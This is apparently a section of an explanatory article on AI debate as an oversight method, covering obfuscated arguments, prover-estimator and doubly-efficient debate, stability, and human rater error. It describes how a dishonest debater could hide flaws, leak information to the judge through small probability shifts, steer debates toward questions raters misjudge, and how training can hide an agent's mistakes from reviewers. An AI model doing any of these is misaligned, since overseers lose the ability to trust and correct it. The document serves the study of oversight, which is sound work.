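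Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can compute only in polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA. This class contains the problems an interactive proof can settle when the prover, Merlin, sends a single proof of polynomial length and the verifier, Arthur, checks it without asking questions. It is essentially NP with a verifier who may use randomness. MA lies inside PSPACE, and researchers believe it is much smaller.

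In practice, the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument. That gives up most of debate's original appeal, which was the hope of trusting an enormous argument after looking at one path through it. Barnes and Christiano point out that if there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters could hand their full proofs to a model trained to check them as a person would.

They made an exception for robust arguments, which fail only if many steps fail. If an argument has 1,000 steps, for example, its conclusion might be false only when at least 100 of them are wrong. Ten random checks would then expose a false conclusion at least 65% of the time. The main proposed repair builds on this idea.

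### Attempts at a repair

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol, avoids the problem by having one debater write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the written argument can be far longer than the AI system's own reasoning, and that splitting the argument up to save work brings the problem back.

The same post describes a trap for liars. Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of their product. If she wrongly claims that a certain range contains none, he can prove it because he knows the factors. This shows that she has been claiming knowledge she doesn't have. The trap works only if Bob can make up problems that Alice can't tell from the real ones and whose answers he secretly knows. He can do this for factoring, but not for another problem in the post,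 which is based on a cryptographic hash function (a scrambling function that is hard to reverse).

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving presented a more general approach in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

The debate begins with Alice's answer and Bob's probability for it. In each round, the steps are as follows.

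1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. The protocol compares what these imply about the claim with the probability he gave it before. Alice gains in proportion to the discrepancy if she named its direction correctly, and loses in proportion if she named the wrong one.
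4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the next round is about that.

In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with q = 10 subclaims, all of which must be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules Bob had to pick the false one, and nine times out of ten he would miss it. Now he says that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim that a person can check directly, her possible rewards are these:

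| Alice says Bob's 90% is | If the subclaim is true (9 in 10) | If it is false (1 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |

Alice can't benefit from a flaw that she can't locate. If she splits a subclaim into ten more and hides the flaw again, Bob gives each of those a 99% chance of being true, and she still can't give more accurate probabilities than he does. Bob needs to be able to say that exactly one subclaim is false, because ten independent chances of 90% would imply a 35% chance that the main claim is true, which would contradict his view that it is false.

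*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that this works in general. For any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who needs only a limited amount of computation beyond hers and whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. But the proof constructs this Bob by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers, so training would still have to find him. The upper bound on his size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims Alice splits each claim into. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. A real Bob might need much less, but the guarantee is only useful when Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

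### Stability and its price

Honest provers must also be able to win, which requires their arguments to be stable. An argument has stability parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together.

The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a certain drug effective. If 400 of 600 studies do, 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. In the worst case, a random quarter of the favourable studies are wrong together. Each then has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong. The parameter is therefore 1 divided by 0.25, or 4. If each study had a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion would have at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

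An argument with ten steps that must all be true has a parameter of 10, because one false step makes the whole argument fail, and a proof with 1,000 essential steps has a parameter of 1,000.

The parameter also sets the rewards. At the start, Alice earns a prize of 1/ρ^(d+1) if a random draw using Bob's probability agrees with her answer. Here d is the depth, the number of times the debate splits a claim. The stakes then rise by a factor of ρ each round and reach 1 in the last. If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument, she can secure an average reward of at least the prize. If Bob lies to deny it to her, he loses more later. A dishonest Alice can expect at most the prize multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term.

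With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/4^6, or 1/4,096, which is tiny compared with the stakes in the last round. The new protocol still improves on the old rules with a Bob who picks at random. If Alice splits each claim into ten, that Bob would find a single flaw hidden at depth 5 only once in 100,000 debates. The new protocol gives a useful training signal after on the order of 4^5, or about 1,000, debates.

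True arguments lose if they aren't stable enough. Suppose Alice has a sound argument in which every claim depends on all ten of its subclaims, again with ρ set to 4 and a depth of 5. Bob can falsely say that her main claim is certainly wrong and spread the doubt evenly, giving each subclaim a 10% chance of being false, then 1%, and so on. By the last round he is wrong by only 1/100,000, so Alice can win only that much from him, which is less than the 1/4,096 prize he has denied her. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities if the argument contained one hidden flaw, so the protocol has no way to separate the two cases and rejects both.

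This is the safer way to fail, but it could exclude many questions. Long mathematical proofs usually depend on every step. The paper suggests having computers verify such proofs and using the protocol for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments that an AI system could find.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning how likely each subclaim is to be true given the answers to others. The July 2026 revision uses marginal probabilities, meaning how likely each subclaim is to be true when nothing is assumed about the others. With a single hidden flaw among ten subclaims, each subclaim has a 90% marginal chance of being true, but no chance if the other nine are true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as co-authors,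 found the error and proved the corrected theorem using the new definition.

### How much the repair changes

Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving on the forum LessWrong. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that the original difficulty was telling them apart from honest arguments that look the same, since one could always have kept the false ones out by rejecting everything suspicious. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title somewhat misleading. The 2026 revision keeps the phrase, though its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

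Irving agreed with her comment and hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. In his view, most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at UK AISI, questioned her conclusion. He suggested that most people who knew of the problem hadn't realised that it need only make debate miss some true answers, and that they should therefore change their minds significantly.

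Barnes has the better case on the problem she originally posed, since the protocol still can't distinguish a sound but fragile argument from an obfuscated one. But Pfau's point matters for safety, because obfuscation could win a debate for a liar under the old rules and is no longer a winning strategy, provided that training finds a good enough Bob.

In August 2026, Irving, who had by then co-founded the alignment research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He expects that it could affect any method in which AI systems help people supervise AI, once people can no longer reliably check the systems. He added that current experiments may not reveal the problem, because today's models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, whereas people can keep a debate going for hours.

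## Doubly-efficient debate and what it assumes about human judgement

An obfuscated argument works because the honest debater lacks the computing power to find its flaw. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this by making Alice write out her argument in full so that Bob can check all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who introduced the method in a 2023 paper, required that the honest side be able to beat a liar with unlimited computing power while doing little more work than solving the problem takes. The judge may consult people only a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. The name refers to these limits on the honest debater and the judge.

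The paper's motivating example is an AI system that drafts laws or contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but paying lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example would be too expensive. The goal is a method in which a rater reads only a few sentences per contract, however long the contract is.

### Writing out every step

The model starts with instructions that people could carry out in T steps, such as "check every clause against what the client asked for". Some steps are mechanical and others need human judgement, which the model represents as an oracle. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, while the judge asks actual people.

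In the simplest protocol, Alice says the instructions lead to "yes" and Bob disputes it.

1. Alice writes out the whole computation, including the human answer she predicts wherever a step needs one.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and checks it, asking a person if it needs judgement. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

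If "yes" is correct, Alice can write out a computation without errors, and Bob has no error to point out. If "yes" is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. The honest debater therefore does the computation about once, which takes on the order of T log T operations. A person answers at most one question, however long the argument is.

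People take part only during training. Once the system is in use, its answer stands unless Bob objects to a step.

Doubly-efficient debate requires the full argument to exist in a form that people could check, given enough time. This excludes the argument of the liar who claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime, because ruling out every possible factor of RSA-2048 one by one would take about 10^308 lines. But it also excludes true claims whose only known arguments are exponentially long, although the 2018 theorem covered those claims, and it excludes conclusions that an AI system reaches quickly but can't explain in steps that people could follow.

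In an extended version, Alice also proposes the plan and justifies it, and people need only be able to check the justification. The method then covers problems in NP, or in MA if the checking is randomised, both with human judgement as an oracle. Barnes and Christiano had also set MA as the limit for debaters with bounded computing power, and MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE.

### Judgements that vary from person to person

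People often disagree, so the paper's main theorem replaces the oracle's fixed answer with the answer of a person picked at random. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a statistical analysis. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires human judgement.

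For each such question, Alice states the probability that a random person would say yes. Suppose she says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a flaw in one study. To draw the outcome, each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, they add up to 1.33, which leaves 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the computation continues as if a person had found a flaw. The draw is fair as long as at least one debater picks at random, so a dishonest Alice can't choose the outcomes to suit herself. This problem didn't arise in the 2018 theorem because it covered only deterministic computations.

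Bob can stop the debate at any step and object to Alice's probability. The judge then asks many people that one question. If close to 75% of them see a flaw, Alice wins; otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never objects, the final outcome of the computation decides the debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time under these rules, whatever the other side does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a companion project, verifies the protocol's correctness in the proof-checking language Lean.

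The theorem applies only to plans that tolerate small errors in the probabilities. The paper measures this tolerance with a number K. If every probability is off by at most some small amount, the chance that the plan ends in "yes" may change by at most K times that amount. Averaging 100 people's answers tolerates such errors, since shifting each person's probability by one percentage point shifts the average by at most one point. Small errors have a much larger effect when the plan asks whether the number of yeses is odd. If each of 100 otherwise certain answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, the result is wrong 43% of the time.

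Excluding such fragile plans seems reasonable. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, argue that people should distrust any conclusion that rests on fuzzy judgements and changes when one of them does. In their protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive. If she claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, one mistake would overturn the majority, so she loses. If she claims two-thirds when most papers are really against her, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support her, and Bob has at least that chance of exposing her by picking one of those she counts at random.

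### How large a constant can be

A "constant" number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. When Bob objects, the judge collects 192 × d² × log 100 answers to the disputed question, where d is 150 × K. With K = 1 and the proof's natural logarithms, this comes to 192 × 150² × 4.6, or about 20 million answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the formula but not this total. The version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 has the same constants as the 2023 version. The Lean proof uses different ones, and the paper advises readers to trust those if in doubt.

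The constants are there to make the proof work and were not chosen for a real panel of raters. But the protocol needs so many answers partly because it requires high precision. Alice loses if the raters' share differs from the share she states by 1/(4d) or more, which is 1/600 when K = 1. If she says 75%, the raters' share has to fall between about 74.8% and 75.2%. By the usual polling formula, an estimate that precise takes about 260,000 people at 95% confidence, which is far fewer than 20 million but still a very large panel. The protocol's 20 million also grows with the square of K, so a plan with K = 10 would need about 2 billion answers.

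Following the plan once with real people would take one human answer per judgement. With the published constants, debate therefore saves human effort in a disputed case only if the plan involves more than about 20 million judgements. The theorem is a real theoretical advance because it shows that the number of human answers needed can stay fixed as arguments grow, but the procedure as written takes too much human effort to be practical.

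The proof also assumes that an honest Alice can predict the share of people who would say yes at every step, with an error of at most 1/1,200. The paper acknowledges that this may overestimate how well AI systems know human judgement, and leaves open whether less precise predictions would be enough.

Even within this narrow tolerance, Alice can shift her probabilities slightly without losing, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. She can use the direction of the shifts to give the judge information about a matter outside the debate, and the amount of information can grow with the number of rounds. She could thus slant what the judge learns while the verdict stays correct. They propose looking for deviations that persist across several rounds, which requires more work from the judge.

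### Human judgement as the definition of correctness

The theorem shows that debate can reproduce the result that people's answers would give, but not that those answers are true. In the contract example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the assumption that "correctness is defined by human judgement".

Suppose a caffeine study is sound, but three-quarters of raters believe it has a clear flaw because they mistake a standard statistical correction for manipulation of the data. Alice says 75% of raters will see a flaw, and she is right. If Bob objects because he knows the study is sound, the judge asks the raters, about 75% of them see a flaw, and Bob loses. The protocol has worked as the theorem guarantees, because an "honest" debater in this model is one who predicts human answers correctly. Its result therefore reflects the raters' mistake, and asking 20 million people would only measure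 more precisely how common that mistake is.

The limit on K protects the result from small errors in the probabilities, but it doesn't help much with large ones. If 5% of well-informed people would see a flaw and 75% of actual raters do, the error is 70 percentage points, and even with K = 1 the final result could change by nearly as much.

Better instructions might help, for example by having raters check specific criteria, consult a statistician or answer the same question in several forms. But someone has to design instructions that correct the raters' shared mistakes, and debate takes the instructions as given. In an online comment, Irving separated the safety of debate into two questions. One is whether the full computation would be safe if people checked every branch of it, and the other is whether training for debate produces the same result. Systematic bias can make the full computation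 unsafe, and then training that reproduces its result doesn't help. Irving's example is safety research done by AI systems, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows for random variation between people, but they leave open whether debate could also work when the oracle answers wrongly on some limited set of questions. They add that in practice the oracle is often a model trained to imitate raters, which makes errors of its own.

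### Letting Bob overrule some answers

Irving gave a partial answer in the 2025 UK AISI post on systematic errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Bob may mark any set of questions up to that fraction, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with his own.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim that would win only because people share certain misconceptions. Bob marks the questions people get wrong and supplies the right answers, so Alice loses. But he can also mark questions people get right and supply wrong answers. A true claim therefore wins only if Alice has an argument that survives every set of errors of that size. This holds if both debaters have unlimited computing power, but what happens otherwise is less clear.

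The rule also has to specify which set of questions the fraction is taken from. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of a million ordinary questions, which is 10,000 questions. Trained debaters might steer every debate to those 10,000, and people would then be wrong every time they were asked. If Bob is allowed to overrule 1% of the questions that debates reach, he can correct only one in a hundred of these mistakes.

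If Bob may instead overrule 1% of ordinary questions, he can correct all 10,000. But he can also defeat any sound argument that rests on fewer than 10,000 judgements by overruling all of them. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, made this point with a different oracle, which determines whether a program ever stops. A debate about one program depends on a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so Bob could overrule every relevant answer. Designers would also need to know how ordinary questions are distributed. They can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but may have no good record of the questions people are normally asked.

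In practice, Bob also can't write out a list covering every possible question, so the post proposes saving a copy of him, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff whether he would mark each question as it comes up. The judge tests Cliff on randomly chosen questions to make sure he doesn't mark too many. Cliff would have to work out which human answers to distrust before the debate has shown which ones matter.

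Other proposals make different assumptions about human mistakes. *How to Avoid Debate* assumes that the final result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers used in the computation are wrong. A single prover is then enough, and if the computation tolerates errors in 1% of the answers, the most efficient protocol has the judge check on the order of 100 of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the person the verifier and allows for errors in the person's checks. Its guarantees depend on how often those errors occur and how often a check passes a false claim, and users of the method must supply both rates.

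### Estimating the error rate

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could find out what ε is. An experimenter who doesn't know the right answers can't count people's mistakes, and nobody knows the answers to the questions that matter most for debate.

Irving replied that a larger team with more time and expertise can sometimes give better answers, and that comparing these with ordinary judgements gives some idea of ε, provided the designers know which questions to sample. Otherwise, they could raise ε until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that debate can guard against while remaining useful, but doesn't show that people's actual error rate is lower.

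Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, objected to describing human error with a single number. Tired or hurried people tend to make scattered mistakes, whereas manipulated people make mistakes in the direction the manipulator chooses. An error rate measured among rested, unpressured people may therefore not hold when a trained debater has chosen the questions.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that training concentrates an AI agent's mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. If so, a low measured error rate is also suspect. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers notice 90 of them. Training removes those 90 and leaves the other 10. The agent now makes fewer mistakes, but reviewers catch none of them, so the measured error rate is zero.

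Debate is supposed to help by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones. The paper acknowledges that this is useful if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but argues that the parts may not always be easy. For example, a safety assessment might require deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another, and experts may disagree about that. Combining the parts is also difficult. Ten studies may all suggest that a system is safe but depend on the same mistaken assumption, and they would then provide much less evidence than ten independent studies.

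The paper suggests testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can grade but non-experts find hard. This could estimate ε for non-experts and show whether it rises when debaters train against non-experts. The tests couldn't measure mistakes that experts share.
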